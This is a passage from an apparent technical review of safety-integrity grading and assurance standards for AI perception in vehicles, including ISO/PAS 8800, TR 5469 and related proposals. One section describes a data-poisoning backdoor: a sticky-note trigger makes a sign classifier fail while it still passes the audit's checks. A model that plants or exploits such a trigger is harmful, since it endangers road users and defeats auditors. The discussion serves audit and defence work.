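For Requirement 30, the team read the documentation and code, looked at the data and concluded that the three datasets were separate and independent. Alagarswamy and colleagues say that images from one recording should not appear in more than one dataset, because consecutive frames of a video are different files but show almost the same scene.

The pass makes the 99% score more credible, but only for images like those in the training set. All three datasets came from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of signs and conditions. The rain test shows how quickly the score can fall when conditions change.

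For Requirement 33, the team used Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each region of an image contributed to the network's answer and displays the result as a heat map. They examined 60 random images of each kind of sign. The network passed because the red areas, which had the most influence, were near the centre, where the sign is.

This is fairly weak evidence. The images were already cropped around the signs, so any network that uses them at all would probably rely on the middle. A heat map also shows which part of the image affects the network's output, but not what the network recognises there. The digits of a 30 sign and an 80 sign are in the same place, so a network that confuses the two could produce a sensible-looking map for both. The classifier that passed this check misread a fifth of the signs in the rain.

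The check could still expose a network that relies on the background, for example one that recognises a sign by the trees behind it. Alagarswamy and colleagues suggest automating the check by measuring how much the background affects the decision. The auditor could then compare a number with a limit instead of judging 2,580 pictures by eye.

A manipulated network might pass all of these checks except perhaps the attack test. BSI describes a poisoning attack in which someone adds mislabelled pictures of signs with a yellow sticky note to the training data. The trained network classifies normal signs correctly and fails only on signs with the note. The datasets can still be independent, and the heat maps of normal signs can still look right. To find the problem, an auditor would have to check where the training data came from or happen to test the trigger.

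### Accidents and attacks under one mark

Requirement 7 covers both rain and deliberate attacks, and it has a single mark at each ASIL. An ASIL depends partly on exposure, which makes sense for rain, but an attacker can choose the situation and may choose a rare one because nobody has tested it.

Pavlitska proposes giving each weakness of a perception network two ratings: the usual ASIL and a security risk based on the impact and feasibility of an attack. For example, a sticker that makes a network see an empty road where there is a vehicle has a high impact. Its feasibility is medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the resulting risk is high.

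The two ratings can differ. Pavlitska finds that implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, are a relatively small safety problem but a larger security problem, because attackers can cause them on purpose. A team that looked only at the ASIL might do too little to prevent them.

The sign audit used the same 90% limit for rain and PGD attacks. The team justified that limit by reasoning about rain on German roads, which doesn't apply to attacks. Without changing the requirement, a carmaker could improve on this by using the hazard analysis to set a limit for weather and the security analysis to set a separate one for attacks.

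### PRISSMA starts from the vehicle's mission

PRISSMA, the French project on automated road transport, also produced a catalogue of requirements, which is an appendix to the report by Régnier and colleagues. The project revised the catalogue substantially after a first round of trials. Its sources include vehicle regulations, the specific needs of AI and requests from other parts of the project.

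PRISSMA starts with what the vehicle has to do. An applicant for approval describes the vehicle's mission and its AI subsystems, divides the checks between audits, simulation, closed test sites and open roads, and must justify leaving out any requirement. In the German scheme, by contrast, the selection starts with the ASIL.

One of the French trials, Paris2Connect, involved an automated shuttle. Of 18 standard driving manoeuvres, the trial covered eight, including stopping for obstacles and dealing with pedestrian crossings, and two more in a limited form. The other eight, including roundabouts and motorway ramps, were outside its scope. An auditor would therefore have no reason to test how the shuttle's AI handles a roundabout, even if an error there would be dangerous.

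In this approach, the system's limits are part of the safety argument, and someone has to make sure the shuttle stays within them. Régnier and colleagues also wanted the requirements to work for all Level 4 vehicles, including delivery robots that move freely within an area instead of following a fixed route. These robots will meet a wider range of situations, which makes exclusions harder to justify.

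Selecting requirements by ASIL would probably save PRISSMA little work, since most core driving functions of a Level 4 vehicle are likely to be ASIL D. PRISSMA instead proposes using risk criteria, such as how often a situation occurs, to help choose test scenarios. This can direct effort to the most important situations even when every function has the same ASIL. Like the exposure rating, though, it could lead to too little testing of rare situations if nobody weighs how severe a failure would be.

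### The follow-up project

BSI called the 2022 results a first step towards a Technical Guideline, its term for a formal document of technical requirements. The next step was AIMobilityAudit, a second project with the same partners, which B2B Cyber Security reported would run until September 2024. According to von Twickel, the plan was to test more of the requirements on more complex systems, including industrial ones, and to find out how well current defences work. The resulting guideline was meant for vehicle type approval.

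*Digital attack surfaces in the car*, an article by the consultancy ADVISORI, describes the outcome as a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria for AI systems. It adds that significant gaps remain in the standards and in how to put testable requirements into practice.

In January 2025, BSI submitted a guideline on the same subject, *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), to the United Nations working party on automated vehicles. The working party put it on the agenda under AI in vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*. The guideline is very probably a product of AIMobilityAudit, since its title closely matches ADVISORI's description.

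The emphasis had moved from a list of requirements to a process for deriving them. The sign audit suggests why this might be useful. "Allowed worst-case error" had no definite meaning until the team chose a type of rain, a measure of accuracy and a limit, and those choices determined the verdict. A good process could require carmakers to explain such choices and let auditors challenge them. Results would be comparable between companies only if the process also specified how strict the limits should be at each level.

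BSI has since published a draft framework for auditing AI more generally, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture. According to usd's *A5* (2026), the framework is for organisations that develop, provide or operate AI systems of any kind, and BSI accepted comments on the draft until 31 August 2026.

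## Should AI be graded by more than the hazard?

An ASIL reflects how much harm a failure could do, but not how hard it is to show that the failure won't happen. In SMIRK, the time-to-collision formula and the pedestrian network can both be ASIL D, even though an engineer can check the formula in an afternoon and nobody knows how to check the network completely. Several proposals therefore add a second measure, such as the AI's role in the system, the complexity of its task or the strength of its tests.

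Most of them build on IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard behind ISO 26262. Its grades are safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1 (lowest) to SIL 4 (highest).

### The AI's role and the available methods

ISO and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it in full. The report covers AI in safety-related systems of every kind and classifies it in two ways. The usage level describes what the AI does:

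| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system that can act on the AI's output automatically | Pedestrian network that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | Network that reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can decide automatically | AI tool that writes the brake logic |
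| B2 | Development tool for a function that cannot | AI tool that helps write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Lane-keeping network behind a steering limiter |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | Voice assistant on its own computer |

Only the pedestrian example resembles one in the report; the others are illustrations. The technology class describes whether developers know how to check the AI. In Class I, they can build and review it with existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. In Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk sufficiently.

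The report combines the two measures in a table:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | An "appropriate set of requirements" for each usage level | No adequate methods known |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

A single network can contain elements of different classes. The software libraries that run it may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. A learned model can still be Class I if it is simple enough that engineers can understand and check its parameters, as they can with the two coefficients of a straight line.

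At levels A1 to C, the table covers only models that finish learning before they go into use. It would not cover a pedestrian detector that kept learning from the car owner's journeys, even if the original network was Class II.

### Three functions in the table

The pedestrian detector is A1 and Class II. TR 5469 works through a similar case, a car whose camera network feeds a system that can brake. It lists seven properties that developers need to address, including how to specify what a pedestrian looks like, whether small changes to an image alter the output, and whether the network is still operating in conditions like those it was trained on. The network is Class II because methods are available to address these properties. For specification, the methods include rules for choosing and labelling the data. For example, two people might label every image independently, and a third might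 label a random 10%.

Careful labelling helps, but it seems too little to justify Class II because it doesn't show that the network misses few enough people. The definitions also give no threshold for when the available methods are too weak and a detector belongs in Class III, so two assessors could classify the same detector differently.

The lane-keeping network that Werling and colleagues describe could be classified as C and Class II. A simple limiter prevents violent swerves, so the network is outside that safety function. It still affects the limiter indirectly, because the more often it steers too hard, the more often the limiter intervenes. This classification works only if gentle drift, which the limiter does not prevent, is rated QM. If the drift has an ASIL, as NHTSA's analysts thought, the network itself has a safety function and is A1.

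A traffic sign reader that controls the car's speed is A1 and probably Class II. That puts it in the same cell as the pedestrian detector, although one might be ASIL A and the other ASIL D.

In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, the German occupational-safety researchers Steimers and Bömer criticise the usage levels in a draft of the report because the levels don't reflect the actual risk from the system and its application. A carmaker would still need the ASIL to decide how strict the "appropriate" requirements should be.

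Steimers and Bömer also object that the technology class depends on compliance with standards and ignores the features of the technology, even though the report was written because the standards do not cover AI. They would prefer a classification based on properties such as complexity and transparency. Under the report's definition, the same network can move from Class III to Class II when someone invents a better verification method. This is arguably useful, since an assessor wants to know whether anyone can check the network today, but it means a classification can go out of date.

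Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that the report's description of AI doesn't fit adaptive control. NASA flew an experimental F-15 with a neural network that adjusted the flight controls so that a pilot could fly normally after the aircraft was damaged. The passage Ladkin quotes divides AI into a model that holds the knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that queries it, but the F-15's network is part of the controller itself. The published text instead distinguishes a model from its parameters, which fits a neural controller better. The table still has no place above level D for a network that keeps learning in use.

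### Data requirements in three grades

An annex to TR 5469 considers whether each software method in IEC 61508 applies to AI. Its conclusions are more optimistic than those Salay and Czarnecki reached about ISO 26262. It accepts formal methods, semi-formal diagrams and boundary-value tests, and it replaces limits on lines of code with limits on the number of nodes, connections or layers. The conclusions differ partly because Salay and Czarnecki asked whether a method works on the trained model, while the report also counts methods that work on the libraries and code around it.

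Another annex grades measures for data and robustness as low, middle or high. Each grade adds to the one below:

| Subject | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data coverage | Some data for each major risk factor | Every pair of particularly relevant factors | A coverage standard that reflects use and severity, such as every group of three |
| Robustness | Ordinary precautions, such as cross-validation | Training on attacked images, or attack tests | Calculating how far an input can safely change; formally checked training |

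Suppose the risk factors for a pedestrian detector are light, weather, posture and how much of the person is hidden, and each has three possible values, which gives 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of values, and 27 to include every group of three. With only nine, the test set could contain people lying down at night and people lying down in fog, but nobody lying down in fog at night.

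These grades could define "more rigorous" for data, which Salay and Czarnecki's proposal does not do. A carmaker could require pairs at ASIL B and groups of three at ASIL D. This would set only a minimum variety of images, and the network may need thousands of examples of each combination.

### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. They originally planned a single document, but that project ended on 6 May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. On the same day, they registered Part 1, which will contain the requirements, as a new project. Part 2 provides guidance, according to the British Standards Institution's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 gives examples. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, ISO/IEC reports.

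*Artificial intelligence*, the page on Part 1 from the German standards institute DIN, describes the specification as a document for use with existing functional safety standards, so it won't replace ISO 26262.

### Adding complexity to the level

Diemert, Millet, Groves and Joyce proposed a safety integrity level for AI, or AI-SIL, in 2023. It combines the level from the hazard analysis with the complexity of the AI's task. They assess the complexity of the input, which they call entropy, and the complexity of the output, which they call non-determinism. The AI-SIL determines how rigorous the work on the component should be.

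For the pedestrian brake, engineers would first separate the conventional parts from the AI. The radar arithmetic and brake logic would stay under the ordinary rules, and only the networks would need an AI-SIL. The pedestrian network would have an ASIL D rating because of the hazard of ghost braking.

The next step is to judge the input by its entropy, which in information theory is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a message. A 52-by-52-pixel colour image contains 8,112 numbers of eight bits each, so its maximum entropy is 64,896 bits, while two 16-bit sensor readings have at most 32. Real images have much less than the maximum because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike, but they still vary far more than two readings.

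The pedestrian detector's output is also fairly complex. It can return several boxes of different sizes anywhere in the image, whereas a sign classifier chooses one of 43 labels. Because its input and output are both complex, the detector would receive a higher AI-SIL than a small network that reads two sensors, even if both are rated ASIL D.

Grading by both the hazard and the difficulty of the task addresses the main weakness of TR 5469's usage levels. It could also reward sensible design. SMIRK's images have the same number of pixels in any weather, but limiting the system to clear daylight and one pedestrian greatly reduces what those pixels can show. An assessor who measured complexity by the number of pixels would miss this benefit, but measuring the real variety of road scenes would rely heavily on judgement.

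A higher grade also helps only if better methods are available. If the detector is already ASIL D and developers are using the strongest methods they know, a higher AI-SIL requires more confidence without giving them a way to get it. TR 5469's Class III at least makes this problem explicit.

### Grading the tests

*Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, describes a proposal to grade the tests instead of the task. Two CARIAD specialists, Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke, developed the concept to fill gaps in ISO 26262 and in ISO/PAS 8800, which they say does not define how AI can achieve an ASIL.

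One approach adds three phases to the development lifecycle: preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. The output of each phase must have properties such as robustness, interpretability and the ability to handle uncertainty, which developers check with machine-learning test methods. As in IEC 61508, each method has a "rigor" value that reflects its effectiveness. More effective methods qualify for a higher ASIL.

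For the pedestrian detector, developers might first check whether the data include children and people at night. After training, they could test robustness with rainy photographs, deliberate attacks or a formal proof, and the proof would presumably earn the highest rating. After deployment, they could check that the network produces the same outputs on the car's chip as on the training computer.

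ISO 26262 uses the hazard to choose the methods. CARIAD's concept also uses the methods to determine which ASIL the evidence can support. If the hazard requires ASIL D but the tests support only ASIL B, the team needs stronger tests or a design that gives the network a less critical role.

A rigorous test can still produce a bad result, as it did when the sign classifier in the German trial badly failed its attack test. A carmaker using CARIAD's approach would therefore need pass limits as well as ratings for the methods, and those limits would probably have to get stricter as the ASIL rises.

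Development teams at Volkswagen already use the method. One developer says it helped them find gaps in their training data, and another says it provides objective criteria for release and reduces late testing in vehicles. These accounts are evidence that the method is practical, though they come from within the same company group. They don't show that a network with tests rated for ASIL D is as safe as conventional ASIL D software.

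*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a paper from the German ExamAI project, states this condition. It discusses adding tables of AI measures for each SIL, but says the measures should be as effective for AI as the existing ones are for programmed software at the same SIL. It describes this as doubtful in practice. A SIL 4 function, for example, is allowed to fail only once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands.

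### Does AI need a SIL of its own?

Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that when an AI system needs a safety integrity level (SIL), engineers can set it in the usual way, because a hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box and considers only what happens if it behaves wrongly. Only the rules for showing that the system meets its SIL may need to change.

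They expect automated driving to need a SIL, but say that assistance systems normally don't if a human can always override them. This is more lenient than NHTSA's lane-centring study, which rated most hazards ASIL B even with an attentive driver.

More importantly, Braband and Schäbe would count a trained classifier's errors as random failures and give the classifier part of the failure budget that hardware normally uses. They argue that failures in ordinary software come from mistakes that rigorous development can reduce, whereas a classifier is a statistical model and can be wrong even if its developers followed every rule.

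For ASIL D, the hardware target is under 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. If the pedestrian network is allowed half of that rate, examines ten images a second (36,000 an hour), and can trigger the brakes with a single false detection, it may make only one such error in 7.2 trillion images. SMIRK's radar check would ease the requirement by reducing the number of images the network examines, but the required error rate would still be extremely low.

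Braband and Schäbe illustrate the statistical approach with a classifier that separates two groups, "left" and "right", using one number. The same mathematics works for a detector that gives every object a score and reports a pedestrian if the score is above a threshold z:

> False alarm: α = 1 − Φ((z − m₁)/σ₁)
> Missed pedestrian: β = Φ((z − m₂)/σ₂)

Here m₁ and σ₁ are the average and spread of the scores for other objects, and m₂ and σ₂ are those for pedestrians. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose other objects average 0, pedestrians average 10, and both spreads are 1:

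| Threshold | False alarms | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 4.8 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 10 million |

The system has to learn the averages and spreads from a sample. If an unlucky sample moves the threshold from 5.0 to 4.8, false alarms nearly triple. An assessor therefore has to consider the uncertainty from training as well as the estimated error rate.

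The calculation also assumes that the scores follow bell curves. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic for this reason, and they make checking the model the main part of a safety assessment. They point to four well-known datasets that have almost identical summary statistics but look very different on a graph. A straight line suits only one of them, so good statistics don't prove that the model is right.

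Braband and Schäbe cite a theorem that a neural network with a single layer of enough neurons can approximate any continuous function. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Developers would also have to justify assuming that a continuous function separates pedestrians from everything else, and they accept that no general argument can justify this assumption.

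### Objections to a failure budget

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes the conventional view that developers meet a safety integrity level (SIL) for software through rigorous methods. AI would then need better methods before it needed a maximum failure rate. Braband and Schäbe have a good objection for trained networks, because even a network built exactly as planned has an error rate. That rate depends on driving conditions, though, so a figure from sunny motorways may be useless in a foggy town.

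Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that very high confidence in a system requires a thorough understanding of its internal design as well as testing. They consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning. If they are right, an assessor can carry out Braband and Schäbe's model check on a one-number classifier but not on a camera network.

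*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) notes that SILs apply to systems or functions, so an individual component doesn't always have to meet the required failure rate itself. Designers can instead add independent components, let a human intervene, or restrict the car to sunny, dry places. This is probably the most practical response for the pedestrian brake, provided the added components are independent.

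AI models can fall far short of railway safety targets. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, whereas SIL 4 allows about one failure in 100,000 years. These figures aren't directly comparable, because accuracy is measured per answer and the SIL target over time. But if every error were dangerous, a model with 99% accuracy that made only one decision an hour would fail about every four days.

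Braband and Schäbe report on a German proposal by Henrik Putzer for a separate AI failure measure, λ_AI. They describe it as similar to a hazard rate but without a concise definition. The German electrotechnical standards body DKE, which is responsible for the VDE-AR-E 2842-61 rules for autonomous and cognitive systems, has focused on the development process and lifecycle. A lifecycle can specify when a team should collect evidence about a pedestrian detector, but the team cannot calculate λ_AI without a definition.

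### One detector under five schemes

All these schemes can start from the same ASIL D pedestrian detector, but they ask for different evidence:

| Scheme | How it grades the detector | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 alone | ASIL D | The software methods for D, where they apply |
| TR 5469 | A1, Class II | Methods that address each relevant property, such as robustness |
| AI-SIL | ASIL D combined with high complexity | More rigorous work than for a simple network at D |
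| CARIAD | ASIL D, which the tests must earn | Highly rated tests of data, training and deployment |
| Braband and Schäbe | The level from the hazard analysis | Analysis of the model, and an error rate within the failure budget |

If a carmaker puts the detector in a slow delivery vehicle where the hazard is only ASIL A, its grade changes under every scheme except TR 5469, which keeps it at A1 and Class II. The developers could still choose less demanding requirements within that cell.

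If the carmaker extends an ASIL D detector from country roads in daylight to city streets at night, the ASIL can't go any higher, but the AI-SIL approach can account for the more complex task. Under CARIAD's scheme, the team might use the same test methods on much more varied data, and under Braband and Schäbe's, the network would have to meet the same error budget in harder conditions.

Suppose two teams use identical methods, but one detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the other misses one in 100,000. Both detectors have the same ASIL, usage level, technology class and task complexity. CARIAD's scheme separates them only if the tests have suitable pass limits. Braband and Schäbe's scheme is the only one that directly makes the error rate a condition of meeting the level, so it most needs a reliable way to measure that rate.

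## What do the current standards for AI in vehicles say about levels?

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has no safety levels of its own. Engineers still assign an ASIL in the hazard analysis, but the specification does not list the methods a neural network needs at each level. According to its introduction, ISO could not write detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because AI has so many uses in cars and changes so quickly. Each project team therefore has to make its own argument that its AI is safe enough.

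ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in any safety-related function. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 includes, for example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. ISO 21448 excludes such a controller because that standard applies only where safety depends on the car interpreting its surroundings. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts some of TR 5469's advice on testing and redundancy but does not use its usage levels or technology classes.

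### The AI safety lifecycle

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, count 49 mandatory requirements across nine clauses of ISO/PAS 8800. The right-hand column below shows how each clause applies to the pedestrian detector.

| Clause | Subject | For a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Safety management | Plan the safety work |
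| 8 | Assurance argument | Argue that the detector is safe enough |
| 9 | Safety requirements | Turn "do not hit pedestrians" into measurable limits |
| 10 | Design | Choose a type of network and any backup, such as a radar check |
| 11 | Data | Specify, collect, label and check the images |
| 12 | Verification and validation | Test the network alone, then as part of the car |
| 13 | Safety analysis | Find out why it misses people and what to change |
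| 14 | Operation | Look for new failures on the road and retrain if necessary |
| 15 | Tools | Check that the training software is reliable |

Vehicle engineers first carry out the hazard analysis under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, then pass the safety requirements from it to the AI team, which refines them. Abbaspour and colleagues list the other inputs to this step, including the range of possible inputs to the network, the safety analysis and any weaknesses that appear in use, so the requirements can change after the car is on sale.

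In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example for the British Standards Institution, Hawkins (2025) lists two cases that the AI team must report to the vehicle engineers: the network does not fully meet a requirement, or it meets the requirement for only some of the possible inputs. If the detector fails in fog, the vehicle engineers could add another kind of sensor or stop the function from operating in fog. This process suits neural networks because they usually fail some of their tests.

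The step from vehicle-level requirements to AI requirements is a weak point. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which they say is not the case for Level 3 systems. Nolte and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability from the vehicle's safety requirements to those on the AI but gives no specific method for it. An ASIL does not specify how many pedestrians the detector may miss, so someone has to set that number before its developers can follow the lifecycle.

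### Numbers and reasons

Clause 8 requires an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI system. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes it as an activity that continues through the whole lifecycle, so a team can't put off work on it until the network is finished.

The argument combines quantitative targets with qualitative reasons. Suppose a detector is allowed to miss up to 3% of pedestrians and misses 2% in a test with 10,000 of them. If the misses are independent, the sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points, so the detector has clearly met its target on those images. The developers still need to explain why the images represent the roads where people will drive the car, why they trust the labels, and why 3% is low enough.

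Nolte and colleagues describe a model by Burton and Herd that divides such an argument into three parts: whether the developers have described the inputs and requirements well enough, whether the data cover them, and whether the network performs well enough. A detector like SMIRK's, which was trained without images of children, could perform well if the test images also lacked children, but there would still be a serious gap in the second part.

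An annex to ISO/PAS 8800 contains an example argument for networks that learn from labelled data. In the August 2024 draft, the example includes "assurance claim points", where developers justify their confidence in an assumption, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning.

This approach predates the specification. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld trace it to a 2017 paper by several colleagues and Burton, who now chairs the ISO working group responsible for ISO/PAS 8800. The paper argued that following ISO 26262 was not enough for functions learned from data, and proposed arguing for their safety from first principles. When Gauerhof and colleagues applied the idea to pedestrian detection in 2018, they noted that the industry had not agreed how much evidence was sufficient. For ordinary software, the method tables in ISO 26262 partly specify this. Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project and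 whoever evaluates its argument must decide.

### Where the ASIL still counts

For the trained model, CARIAD's specialists appear to be right that ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how AI can achieve an ASIL. ISO organised the clauses by activity, not by level, and according to the introduction, the document does not provide detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk. The closest link between AI and ASILs is Annex C, a gap analysis of ISO 26262 as applied to machine learning. In the 2024 draft, this annex adapts Part 6 of ISO 26262, which contains the graded software methods. But the annex is only informative, so developers can conform to ISO/PAS 8800 without following it.

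The ASIL still matters in several places around the model:

- **The hazard analysis.** ISO/PAS 8800 leaves this to other standards. If engineers rate ghost braking ASIL D under ISO 26262, the requirement they pass to the AI team is also ASIL D.
- **Conventional software.** Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain that ISO 26262 still applies to the function as a whole and to every component that isn't an AI model. Ordinary code that resizes the camera image falls under ISO 26262 even if it is part of the AI system.
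- **Hardware and ordinary bugs.** Hawkins lists a requirement to follow ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and "classic" systematic faults. The failure targets for an ASIL D chip therefore still apply when the chip runs a neural network.
- **Choosing tests.** Developers must use an appropriate combination of four ISO 26262 methods: analysing the requirements, grouping similar inputs, testing boundary values and guessing likely errors. ISO 26262 grades these methods by ASIL, but this requirement asks only that the combination be appropriate.

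A carmaker can also design the system so that most of the ASIL falls on parts other than the network. Skoglund and colleagues examined a network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat uncontrollably or release gas into the passenger compartment. In their design, a simple monitor checks the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. The monitor contains no AI, so engineers can develop it to a high integrity level by ordinary methods.

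Unless the monitor catches every dangerous failure of the network, the network keeps some of the safety requirements. Skoglund and colleagues left the network with several, covering problems such as estimates that get stuck at a plausible value or are consistently too low, and they tested it with disturbed sensor readings. For those requirements, the developers still have no list of methods for each ASIL.

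A pedestrian detector is harder to monitor than a battery because no simple measurement like voltage shows when the camera has missed someone. Radar can detect an object ahead, but a monitor that braked for every radar object would cause the ghost braking that the detector is meant to prevent.

### A stop-sign detector, step by step

Hawkins' example, from January 2025, is a network that finds traffic signs for an automated vehicle, with requirements that concentrate on stop signs. Vehicle engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. If they allowed one miss and expected 500 signs, for instance, the acceptable probability of missing each sign would be 1 in 500. Hawkins does not give the actual figures. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the engineers also work out how often the network must detect it, and from how far away, for the car to stop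 comfortably.

This leads to three layers of requirements:

| Layer | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Safety requirements for the network | Detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres; report no false stop sign in over 99% of frames; locate signs to within 1.2 metres |
| Machine-learning requirements | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90; maintain it across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign |
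| Data requirements | Use images like those from the car's camera; include only signs found on UK roads; draw each box around the whole sign, even if part of it is hidden; have equal numbers of each sign; cover every viable combination of conditions |

A network could meet the first requirement by detecting stop signs in 95% of frames, yet miss one sign in 20 in every frame, and the car would drive through those signs. SMIRK's specification deals with this kind of problem by also limiting misses within short sequences of images, and a stop-sign detector would need a similar limit.

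The limit on false detections is also quite loose for a single frame. At ten frames a second, it allows nearly six false stop signs a minute. The car's decision software has to filter these out, for example by waiting for several detections in the same place. It can do this only if the errors don't persist from frame to frame, but an advertising board that looks like a stop sign may cause a false detection in every frame.

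### From metres to a single score

Mean average precision (mAP) combines how many of the real signs the network finds (recall), how many of its detections are correct (precision), and how well its boxes fit. Developers measure the fit by dividing the area where the predicted and correct boxes overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 20 pixels square and one is shifted five pixels sideways, they overlap by 300 pixels and cover 500 in total, a ratio of 0.6. A detection counts as correct only if this ratio is high enough.

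For each type of sign, developers then vary how confident the network must be before it reports a sign, plot precision against recall, and measure the area under the curve. The mAP is the mean of these areas across all types of sign.

A score of 0.90 does not guarantee that the network meets the safety requirements. A network could find a stop sign in 90% of the relevant frames, make no false detections and draw every box well. Its average precision would be 0.90, so it would pass the machine-learning requirement but fail the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames. Hawkins says that developers have to justify the 0.90 threshold by showing that it satisfies all three safety requirements. This example suggests that they would need either a higher threshold or a separate limit on missed signs.

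### The data and the evidence

The example starts with about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of German road sign. The developers remove signs that don't exist in the UK, combine rare wildlife warnings into one class, and use only some of the many speed-limit signs. They train the people who label the images, and they check random samples of the labels. Too few images show heavy rain, so the developers also generate some artificially.

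The requirement to cover every combination of conditions is hard to meet. Hawkins uses four grades each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for light, obstruction and damage, which gives 1,728 combinations. Even one image of each of 43 signs in each combination would take 74,304 images, more than the original collection contained. Some combinations are not viable. Developers can fill gaps with artificial images, but they then have to show that the artificial weather is realistic.

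They train many networks, starting from one that an automated truck had used, and keep those that meet both machine-learning requirements. They then choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. People who did not develop the network create the verification data, which include difficult combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 until the artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. But the requirement covers fog from "none" to "high", and the example gives no haze value for "high". If "high" is above 0.5, the network has failed the requirement. Among other responses, Hawkins suggests letting the system operate only up to a certain level of fog.

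The assurance argument includes all of this, from the first safety requirements to the haze test, so an assessor has far more to examine than a single accuracy figure. But the example never mentions an ASIL. If engineers changed the rating for missing a stop sign from B to D, the 95% and the 0.90 would stay the same unless the vehicle engineers also decided to allow fewer misses per 1,000 miles.

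### ISO 21448 replaces the letter with a rate

ISO 21448 assigns no ASIL to the shortcomings it covers. Engineers still consider how severe the harm could be and whether people could prevent it, then set an acceptance criterion for how much residual risk is reasonable. For example, the criterion could be that the function should cause no more harm than comparable systems already on the road.

From this criterion, engineers can calculate how often the car may behave dangerously:

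> R = A / (P_E · P_C · P_S)

A is the acceptable rate of harm. P_E is the probability that the car is in a situation where the behaviour is dangerous, P_C is the probability that nobody then prevents a crash, and P_S is the probability that the crash causes the harm in question.

Suppose a carmaker accepts one serious injury from ghost braking, or braking without cause, per 100 million hours. Another car is close behind 10% of the time, its driver fails to stop in 10% of those cases, and 10% of the resulting crashes cause a serious injury. One ghost braking event in 1,000 then causes a serious injury, so the car may ghost brake at most once every 100,000 hours. If half of the following drivers failed to stop, the limit would be once every 500,000 hours.

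An ASIL depends on severity, exposure and controllability. Each step on the exposure and controllability scales represents roughly a factor of ten, so adding the class numbers is a crude way of multiplying the probabilities. ISO 21448 lets engineers keep the result as a rate instead of converting it to a level. A rate is more useful for a neural network because developers can compare it with the network's error rate, although they may not be able to measure a very low error rate.

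Under ISO 21448, two carmakers could justify different acceptance criteria for the same function, whereas under ISO 26262 the same three ratings always give the same ASIL. If both carmakers state their criteria openly, others can at least compare how much risk each accepts.

### Automated driving without a fixed list of methods

ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems at SAE Levels 3 and 4. It deals with the complete system, including how the car reaches a safe state when something goes wrong and how the manufacturer monitors it in use. ISO describes Annex B of the specification as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO/PAS 8800 lists ISO/TS 5083 as one of the standards engineers may follow for the hazard analysis.

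For a pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi, ISO/TS 5083 places the network's requirements in the context of everything else that keeps people safe, such as other sensors, cautious driving near parked cars and remote support. It does not add another set of grades to ASILs. Engineers still have to work out how much of the taxi's acceptable risk to allocate to the detector, the step that Werling and colleagues find missing for Level 3.

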